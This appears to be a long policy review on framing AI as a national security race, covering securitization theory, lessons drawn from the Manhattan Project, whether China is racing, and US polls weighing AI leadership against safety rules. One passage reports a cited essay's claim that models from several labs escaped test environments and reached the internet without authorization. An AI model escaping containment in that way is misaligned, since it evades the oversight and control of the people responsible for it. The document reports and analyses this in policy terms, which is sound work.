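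The atomic case fits the thesis well. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but as Matthew Rendall recounts in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman only half believed in it and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Some of the other cases are less clear. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests adding the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a case of cooperation. Futerman, who largely agrees with Sears, reports that the US security establishment consistently treated nuclear winter as implausible, which is hard to reconcile with great-power agreement. There are so few cases that reclassifying two or three changes the pattern.

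Sears's definition also creates a problem, because it counts an attempt as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. To show that national framing causes such failures, a researcher would have to measure which account was dominant before the result was known. Even then, rivalry might explain both the framing and the failure, since governments that already distrust each other tend to talk about national survival and struggle to sign treaties. If rivalry is the main cause, advocates who change their vocabulary will achieve little.

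In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall builds on Sears's explanation of these failures but puts more weight on timing. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity, and by the time most of them recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse, so the living get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the risk. Rendall thinks AI may follow the same course if the danger looks small in any one year. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov also focus on time, particularly on how warnings about such threats present humanity's future as finite. They count every attempt so far to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change as a failure. If timing is the main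 obstacle, how early advocates warn about AI matters more than how they frame the warning.

### Futerman's case against "Situational Awareness"

Futerman used Sears's thesis to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which he posted under the name Deogin a month after the essay appeared. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government race to superintelligence helps cause that race, because it leads officials to see AI as a contest for national survival. Once they do, they stop considering a moratorium or a joint international project, and the race continues even if no serious competitor exists.

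This holds only if Aschenbrenner is asking readers to protect the nation rather than humanity, and there is good evidence that he is. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone.

Futerman's argument also requires that a government which has accepted the race frame will find it hard to slow down. This is his most important disagreement with Aschenbrenner, because Aschenbrenner's plan is to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. Futerman thinks governments rarely do this once they believe their survival is at stake. The Manhattan Project supports his view, since it continued after Germany surrendered. But most of his evidence comes from Sears's cases and has the same weaknesses.

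The influence of a single essay is harder to establish. Futerman notes that experts helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole, but that in the 1940s the scientists who wanted international control of nuclear weapons lost to people who wanted to build them. He also says that governments were already treating AI as a route to national supremacy. If so, Aschenbrenner may have strengthened a view that officials already held. Two years after his essay, they had still not started the project he proposed.

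Finally, the alternative has to be possible. Futerman has acknowledged that he did not fully argue for this. Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung offer some support in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, there is still time to propose restraint to Beijing, but American officials would also have to share their view of China.

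### The valley

In 2025 Futerman suggested that the danger rises and then falls as officials take AI more seriously. He called the dangerous stretch a "valley of doom".

When officials are only mildly concerned, ordinary worries about jobs, children's safety or faked videos can slow AI, because nobody overrides them in the name of national survival. Public unease slowed human gene editing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe without any consensus that these threatened humanity. A few officials who fear catastrophe can also win modest measures, such as the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute.

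The valley begins when officials realize that superintelligence could bring decisive military power and conclude that they must get it before China does. They see the AI itself as the threat only when their concern grows further, and a treaty or a halt becomes realistic at that point. An advocate who convinces a senator that AI will decide the balance of power, but not that it may be impossible to control, could therefore do more harm than one who never speaks to the senator.

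The argument assumes that officials will notice the military advantage before the risk of losing control. Futerman does not show this, and he admits that his scale combines several things: whether officials think superintelligence is possible, whether they think it would be decisive, how high a priority they give it, and what they think the threat is. These need not rise together, since a senator might worry a great deal about control and very little about China. If that is common, the harm comes from what officials believe rather than how concerned they are, and an advocate could avoid the valley by talking about control first.

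He also assumes that security concerns override ordinary ones. They often do, as they overrode civil liberties in the war on terror. But by his own account, attempts to treat Covid as a security emergency failed in parts of the United States because of economic concerns.

The way out of the valley is the least certain part, and nobody has yet observed a government going all the way through on AI. Futerman thinks a serious accident could change officials' minds, but only if they blame the AI. If they blamed terrorists or China, they would probably race harder. Rendall's account of the bomb gives another reason for doubt, since a government that has raced for years will have companies, budgets and war plans that depend on the race continuing.

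### When security arguments might help safety

Some safety measures need resources that security institutions already have. Protecting model weights from Chinese spies takes counter-intelligence officers, testing whether a model could help build a weapon may take classified knowledge, and stopping a training run against a company's will takes legal authority. Belfield thinks that securitization may be necessary to motivate action and international cooperation, though he warns that governments could use it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. The book chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* takes the stronger view that securitization can become a duty, regardless of what leaders believe. On this view, if superintelligence really could kill everyone, a government that kept to normal procedures for the sake of good process might be failing its citizens.

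National self-interest can also lead to restraint. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union still regarded each other as their main enemy, but they agreed to limit missile defences, largely because each feared that defences would speed up the arms race and weaken deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* make a similar appeal to self-interest to argue for restraint in AI. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that national and existential security are often intertwined, since a nation cannot survive a catastrophe that destroys civilization.

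Futerman co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, so he does not oppose every national security argument for restraint, but he considers this one fragile. For it to work, officials would have to believe that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that each side could detect the other's secret projects, and that a rival would risk war to stop one. An official who accepted the first claim but doubted the other two would have heard a good case for racing.

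Appealing to humanity has dangers of its own. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who gets to define humanity and decide what protecting it requires. They fear that a "global security elite" would make these decisions and extend the habits of national security to the whole planet. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government that answers every risk with emergency powers may never give them up. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which they think leads to worldwide surveillance.

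One way to avoid both problems is to keep AI out of security politics as far as possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that managing AI's risks through normal policymaking allows more durable and cooperative responses than identifying threats does. Testing standards and reporting duties fit this approach easily. Normal policymaking seems less likely to produce a worldwide halt, which would be an exceptional measure whatever its supporters called it.

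### How security language could weaken safety rules

Even without a crash programme, framing AI as a race could do damage by making ordinary rules look unpatriotic. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, for example, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in the same speech described authoritarian governments using AI to undermine other nations' security. Abiri argues that the belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

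His case against weakening AI rules is itself a national security argument, covering three periods. In the near term, weaker rules help foreign governments carry out cyberattacks and mass-produce disinformation. Later, they put biological weapons within reach of small groups, as AI models learn to guide people through the steps that once required a state laboratory. In the long term, they remove the tools for keeping AGI under human control. He uses "mutually assured deregulation" to mean that each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, leaving all of them less safe.

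Abiri argues persuasively that companies and officials use the race in this way. How much it changes policy is less clear, because companies would lobby against costly rules even without competition from China. His evidence that good rules do little to slow innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, including car emissions standards. Frontier AI companies release models months apart, so a long approval process might hurt them more than it hurt carmakers.

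In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, examine who decides how much risk is acceptable. They discuss Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which ones to take.

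Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over that decision, and justify doing so by citing the race with China and speculative risks of extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West call one result "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have strict meanings in engineering, but AI developers use them for much looser checks. A military that trusts those checks will install unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit, so a policy meant to strengthen national security weakens it. Military standards can also influence civilian ones, which would spread the problem to hospitals or power grids.

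Starr's career is a partial counterexample to the idea that security races destroy safety rules. American institutions set limits for civilian nuclear power during the Cold War, so a government can fear a rival and still hold engineers to a strict standard. But the secret wartime bomb project never had to pass a democratic test of acceptable risk, and an AI project run in the same secrecy might not either. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they group safety organizations with the companies, because some of those organizations use the risk of extinction to argue for a halt, which is the opposite of rapid military adoption.

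### Predictions that evidence could refute

Each of these theories implies something that later events or research could contradict. They can still seem to explain any outcome, because a supporter can always reply that officials have not yet fully accepted the threat.

- Securitization theory predicts that once officials accept AI as a threat to national survival, they will act through secrecy, exemptions and emergency powers. It would be in trouble if they accepted the threat and went on handling AI through open hearings and ordinary laws. Public opinion is a weaker test, because the audience that matters may be a few dozen people.
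- If Sears is right, the United States and China should fail to agree on serious limits as long as each sees the other as the greater danger. A verified agreement between two governments that still felt that way would count heavily against him.
- Futerman's valley implies that officials who learn more about superintelligence will at first become keener to race. Interviews with the same lawmakers over time could test this. If most of them moved towards restraint from the start, there would be no valley to cross.
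- Abiri's argument and that of Khlaaf and Myers West suggest that safety rules should weaken where officials talk most about the race. Strict testing requirements that passed because of fears about China would be evidence against them.
- Those who defend the security argument should expect it to win binding safety measures that other arguments had failed to win. If it brings only subsidies, military contracts and faster permits for data centres, they are wrong about what it can do for safety.

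## How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits AI

Predictions about how governments will handle AI draw heavily on how they handled the atomic bomb. Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison can mislead people if they misremember how the wartime project went, or if AI differs from the bomb in a way that matters for the policy they want.

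### Racing a programme that had already stopped

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but Germany was not competing for most of the project. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons why the German leadership decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Workers and raw materials were scarce and were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire.

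Belfield concludes that the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade, because a government at peace would have struggled to justify the cost. He speculates that if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, international control might have been more likely to succeed. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead assumes a delay of only several years, after which several countries would probably have built the bomb at about the same time.

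Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when the CIA and the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. In 1961 American intelligence found that it had four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, had been so sure of this "missile gap" that he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission among people who work on AI risk, and worries that they could talk a government into a needless sprint.

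Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, replied that this was partly hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the prospect was so terrible that even a modest chance of it could justify a race. If a German monopoly would have been ten times as harmful as an unnecessary American bomb, and an American bomb would have prevented that harm, racing made sense whenever the chance of a German bomb was above one in ten. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start. But the case for racing looks weaker for AI if a rushed project could itself cause the catastrophe.

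The Manhattan Project proved harder to stop than to start. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and the threat of deportation kept him from telling colleagues why. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after 1961 either. An AI project started out of fear of China might be just as hard to stop if that fear proved unfounded.

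Belfield chose cases in which governments' fear of a rival was unfounded, but governments also underestimate rivals. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four. Belfield calls his essay a cautionary tale and does not claim to know which error is more common. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also acknowledges that some sprints for new weapons are justified. The history therefore supports finding out what a rival is doing more than it supports a general case for or against racing.

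### Secrecy and spies

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He also tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about fission. According to Hatz, the researcher Katja Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, though he probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

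The Army enforced the Manhattan Project's secrecy, but Soviet spies still got in. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) examines what the bomb projects can teach developers of technologies such as AI. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that even with security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leader would have little time to do it. Aschenbrenner wants to use part of an American lead to work on safety, and Harris and Harris want to secure the research before advancing. Ord's conclusion casts doubt on both plans, which need better security than the Manhattan Project achieved.

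The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and it did not use that position to stop the Soviet programme. Anyone who expects a short lead in superintelligence to bring permanent dominance has to explain why AI would be different. Aschenbrenner's explanation is that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's weapons, but this is a claim about future technology that the Manhattan Project does not support.

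Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to correct. Belfield notes that officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, which helped the belief in a missile gap persist. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part in governing new technologies. A closed AI project could make it harder for outsiders to challenge a false report about China or a complacent one about the project's own safety.

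### What happened to the scientists

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared himself with Szilard and recommends a history of the bomb to his employees, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Szilard's experience is discouraging for scientists who hope to steer a government project from inside. In July 1945 he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. According to Belfield, Szilard and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, both lost their security clearances after the war.

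Belfield advises AI researchers not to give up their power too easily. A commenter objected that the physicists had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose. Belfield answered that they could also have threatened to leave. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb, but most stayed with the programme after the government overruled them. Belfield thinks researchers' reluctance to work on autonomous weapons has slowed the American military's progress, which suggests that refusing to take part can work. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* also treats scientists' influence, and the moral responsibility it brings, as the Manhattan Project's main lesson for AI.

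The heads of AI companies have more power than Szilard did, because they control the laboratories. A government takeover would take that control away from them. Safety-minded researchers who support a national project in the hope of shaping it would be giving officials the power that Groves and Byrnes used to exclude the physicists.

### The failure of international control

Governments briefly took proposals to share control of atomic energy seriously. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of the danger of an arms race. In March 1946 an official American committee, advised by consultants under Oppenheimer, proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that an international body control the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, the plan relied on openness and cooperation between the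 United States and the Soviet Union, with no immediate punishment for violations.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative at the United Nations, altered the proposal and presented it in June 1946. It would have required the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections in return for an American promise to eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan within days. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946, but *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post about lessons for superintelligence, describes haggling that continued until the Soviet test of 1949.

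Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, put more weight on the plan itself, which Moscow saw as a way to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Aschenbrenner models his offer to other countries on that treaty, but he would make it from a position of American superiority, which is closer to the situation in which the Baruch Plan failed.

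Supporters of restraint can take some encouragement from the episode. A proposal that would normally have sounded naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from people who cared mainly about national power. However, this happened only after two cities were destroyed, and the support did not last. AI has had no comparable shock. The *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported models that escaped test environments and reached the internet without authorization. This alarmed Washington, but the essay argues that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure, because they did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them.

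### One weapon and a general-purpose technology

The Manhattan Project built one kind of weapon, while AI has uses in nearly every part of the economy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that the wartime model would therefore be a strategic mistake. They think that a country will gain most from AI by spreading it through schools, hospitals and businesses, and that a secret military project would make people distrust it. They point to nuclear power, which is still associated with the bomb even though, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

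Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme, which cost a similar share of GDP but was civilian and open. Under their plan, the government would fund safety research, new approaches that companies neglect, public data and a great deal of electricity, and would present AI to China as a peaceful scientific project. But Apollo was also a race against a rival, and they still want the United States to lead in AGI. Using Apollo as the model changes how the government would build the technology and who would benefit, but doesn't address the objection that nobody should build it yet.

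AI's many uses also weaken the case for racing less than the case for a single secret project. Aschenbrenner could agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still expect it to decide wars. Zaidi and Dafoe raise a more serious difference, which is that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, while more capable AI has no obvious point at which it would stop being useful. If there is no such point, rivals may never reach the kind of stalemate that made nuclear arms control possible. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are in effect an attempt to create that stalemate artificially.

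### Companies, investors and public release

Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies do most of the work on AI. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolize AI. The historian Adam Tooze objected to the comparison mainly because of ownership in an October 2026 *Financial Times* column. In *Against historic normalization*, a post about the column, he writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive dangerous technology. He also repeats a colleague's observation that shutting down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

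Tooze is right that the money at stake makes a pause harder. A government that halted frontier AI would hurt investors and pension funds as well as a few laboratories. But the Manhattan Project had no shareholders and still continued after its original purpose was gone, so private ownership is only one reason dangerous projects continue. Tooze also suspects that people choose historical comparisons because they end well. They mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima, and remember that the world survived the nuclear arms race.

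Some parts of the wartime model do not require government ownership. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasizes that scientists made the breakthroughs while the Army built, guarded and supplied the sites. This resembles the division of labour that Harris and Harris recommend, and it makes the comparison a better argument for protecting AI companies from spies than for replacing them.

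AI companies decide every few months whether to release a model to the public, a kind of decision the Manhattan Project never faced. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Releasing a model kills nobody directly, but other people may later use it to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

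Company heads had somewhat less freedom by late 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* reported that the executive branch used "a heavy hand" with two Anthropic models, and that leading labs had been saying since April that they were withholding research models because they were too dangerous to release. Government involvement and withheld models make AI more like the bomb than it was in 2021, when Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as international, widely held and public. But the basic methods are still public, and Chessen and Martell think any attempt to restrict them now would fail.

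### A project without a finish line

The scientists at Los Alamos knew they had to make a bomb, and in July 1945 they could see that it worked. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a clear goal matters because a crash programme works only after researchers have broken a problem into parts that many people can solve at once. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had a list of engineering problems to solve, such as how to enrich uranium.

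Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AGI had probably not reached the stage where money could buy rapid progress. One reason was that no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded one. They estimated that a programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost roughly $80 billion a year, more than they thought the private sector could afford. Five years later, the largest cloud companies planned to spend almost four times as much on infrastructure in a single year. By Levin and Maas's test, this suggests that investors now believe money can buy rapid progress, though many are paying for products they can sell soon and may not care about AGI.

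People still disagree about what would count as AGI or superintelligence, so a government could claim to be winning the race, or warn that it was losing, without anyone being able to check. The success of a safety project would also be hard to verify. A test explosion proved that the atomic bomb worked, but an AI system that behaves well in every test might still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. Hammond's proposal would also have to meet Levin and Maas's condition. Billions of dollars would help if researchers can already divide the problem of controlling AI into manageable parts. If they are still missing a basic idea, the money might achieve as little as it would have for a bomb programme in 1932, before fission was discovered.

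### Uranium and computer chips

Nuclear arms control depends heavily on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count. Several proposals for AI give advanced chips the same role. Sastry and colleagues, as summarized by Hatz, argue that chips are a good target because they are physical objects made by few companies, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. In a 2023 study of nuclear inspections, Baker similarly concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

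Chips differ from uranium in two important ways. They aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden store of them. And once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model without the data centre that trained it, whereas someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the plutonium. The *Hindustan Times* column predicted that running an advanced Chinese model would soon take less than $300,000 of hardware, and noted that developers were adapting some features for laptops and phones. Controlling chips therefore looks more promising for limiting the largest training runs than for stopping people from using existing models. A treaty against building superintelligence would mostly need to limit those training runs.

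### Is China racing?

Whether today's AI race is real depends on what "race" means. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned the Manhattan Project's real lessons, the value of talent and steady research funding. Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and another between the United States and China.

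A plan for industrial leadership is weak evidence of a state crash programme for superintelligence. Talent and steady funding are closer to ordinary science policy than to a wartime sprint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the American story of the race may misrepresent what China is trying to do. It traces how companies used the story to ask for military partnerships, export controls and less regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

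The companies' financial interest in the story doesn't make it false. Szilard had no financial motive for warning about Germany and was still wrong about the race, while an arms manufacturer can be right about an enemy. The signs Belfield suggests watching for would be better evidence: top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large concentrations of chips, unusual government spending and intelligence on officials' plans. Chinese companies regularly release advanced models for anyone to download, which fits poorly with a secret national sprint but makes sense as commercial competition, since free models undercut American prices. There could still be a hidden programme alongside the public ones.

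The US and Chinese governments were still talking in September 2026. During a summit that month, Hindustan Times described Washington as waiting for Beijing to take a similar view of the risks of open-weight models. That suggests a disagreement over how to control AI rather than an all-out race, although governments can negotiate and compete at the same time.

Chessen and Martell warn that an American crash programme meant to win an AI race could provoke China into a militarized one. The United States might lose that race, because it would favour whichever country could build power stations and data centres fastest. China planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and by their account it was adding five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. Someone can also believe in the race and favour a different policy. Ferguson thinks the race is real and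 more dangerous than the nuclear one, and he calls for strategic doctrine and arms control.

In 1942, learning that Germany had given up on an atomic bomb would have removed the United States' main reason for racing to build one. Evidence that China had no interest in AGI would weaken the case for a government crash programme today, but it would not by itself slow the race between American companies such as OpenAI and Google.

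### When the differences are useful

Hatz responds to those who dismiss the nuclear comparison by arguing that the differences can be useful too, because understanding why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI can teach us something. For example, many researchers have explained that the International Atomic Energy Agency would be a poor model for AI because software is hard to inspect and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. These objections led some of them to look at chips instead, or at combinations of several institutions.

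The 43 works in her review fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The Manhattan Project belongs mainly to the first, and research has shifted towards later treaties, inspections and the regulation of power stations. Some of this work is directly relevant to a safety programme. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust, because each side may have to reveal secrets. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and commercial innovation and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

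Hatz's search probably favoured the comparison. She included only works that sought lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so scholars who dismissed the comparison as useless would not appear. Her review is good evidence that careful people can get ideas from nuclear history. Her defence of the comparison also applies better to scholars than to politicians. A researcher can spend twenty pages on how chips differ from uranium, but a senator who hears a call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" is likely to come away thinking of the money, the urgency and the enemy.

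## What opinion surveys show about racing and safety

Most Americans tell pollsters that it matters for their country to lead the world in AI, but most also choose safety rules over speed when they have to pick one. Supporters of a race and supporters of restraint can therefore both cite real polls to claim public support. The majority for safety is very large when pollsters mention only slower development, and usually smaller when they say that China could take the lead.

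### How much people want to lead

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 adults in its American Life Panel how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. The scale ran from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. The figures were almost the same, 72% and 38%, when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader. Men and older people rated American leadership as more important than women and younger people did. RAND broke the answers down by sex, education and age but not by party.

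RAND's survey question didn't ask people to compare winning the AI race with other priorities, so it can't support RAND's conclusion that the public appears to see winning as a top national priority. The survey also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that worry about Chinese AI comes mostly from broader views of China. If so, much of that worry would exist regardless of what advocates said about the technology.

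A year later the figure looked much lower. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over, and 26% among those under 30.

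Enthusiasm for leading may have declined, but these two polls are poor evidence of it. RAND's 72% includes everyone above the middle of its scale, while Pew's 43% leaves out the 34% who answered "somewhat important" and would have raised it to 77%. The top answers are a little easier to compare. In RAND's survey, 37% chose 10, while the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show 22% choosing "extremely important", but a ten-point scale and a list of phrases still don't measure quite the same thing.

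Polls that ask about several goals give a better idea of where leadership ranks. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC published one in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China, but most people in both parties wanted human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

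### What people choose when they have to choose

Pollsters who ask about trade-offs have described what would be given up in very different ways. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep its safety and data protection rules for AI even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and mentioned China in neither option. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults preferred keeping the rules and 9% preferred faster development.

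Other pollsters did mention competition with China. The December 2025 poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offered a choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) describes a poll that asked whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a Change Research poll that made voters choose between stricter rules and protecting America's lead. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, gave Americans a similar choice in a poll for the polling firm Public First.

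| Poll | Date and sample | Stated cost of choosing safety | Chose safety | Chose speed or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup | 2025, US adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Giving up rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz for Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Potentially losing the lead to China | A majority | A minority |
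| Napolitan News Service | March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% |
| Dupont and colleagues for Public First | May 2024, US adults | Countries such as China taking the lead | 35% | 43% |

Safety led by 71 points in Gallup's question and by 10 in Napolitan's, but trailed by 8 in the Public First poll. Results tend to be closer when the wording makes it plainer that China could end up ahead. Change Research is a partial exception because it found a majority for stricter rules even with that warning, though Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority. The polls also differ in other ways. Public First asked its question in 2024, when far fewer people used AI, and 23% of Napolitan's respondents said they weren't sure.

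Republicans and Democrats differ less on regulation than the political argument over it suggests. In the Napolitan poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. In the Change Research poll, Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose regulation, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead. In a second Fox News poll, of 1,002 voters in May 2026, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

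### How one person can give both answers

Suppose a pollster asks a voter in Ohio how important American leadership in AI is, and she says 10 out of 10. She thinks it would be very bad if China took the lead, and rates that harm at 50. She rates the harm of an AI system escaping human control at 100.

Without strict rules, she thinks there is a 20% chance that China takes the lead and a 20% chance that somebody loses control of a dangerous system. Her expected harm is 0.2 × 50 plus 0.2 × 100, or 30. She thinks strict rules would raise the first risk to 40% but cut the second to 5%, which lowers her expected harm to 0.4 × 50 plus 0.05 × 100, or 25. She therefore chooses the rules, even though she cares intensely about leading and accepts that they make losing the lead more likely.

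Now suppose a second pollster tells her that strict rules mean China *will* take the lead. The expected harm of the rules rises to 55, and she chooses speed. Her values haven't changed, but she now expects the rules to do more harm. If she thought that China was already ahead and would stay there whatever America did, she would go back to choosing the rules, because they could no longer lose America the lead. This may describe many people. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, so few of them would accept the premise of a question about giving up America's lead.

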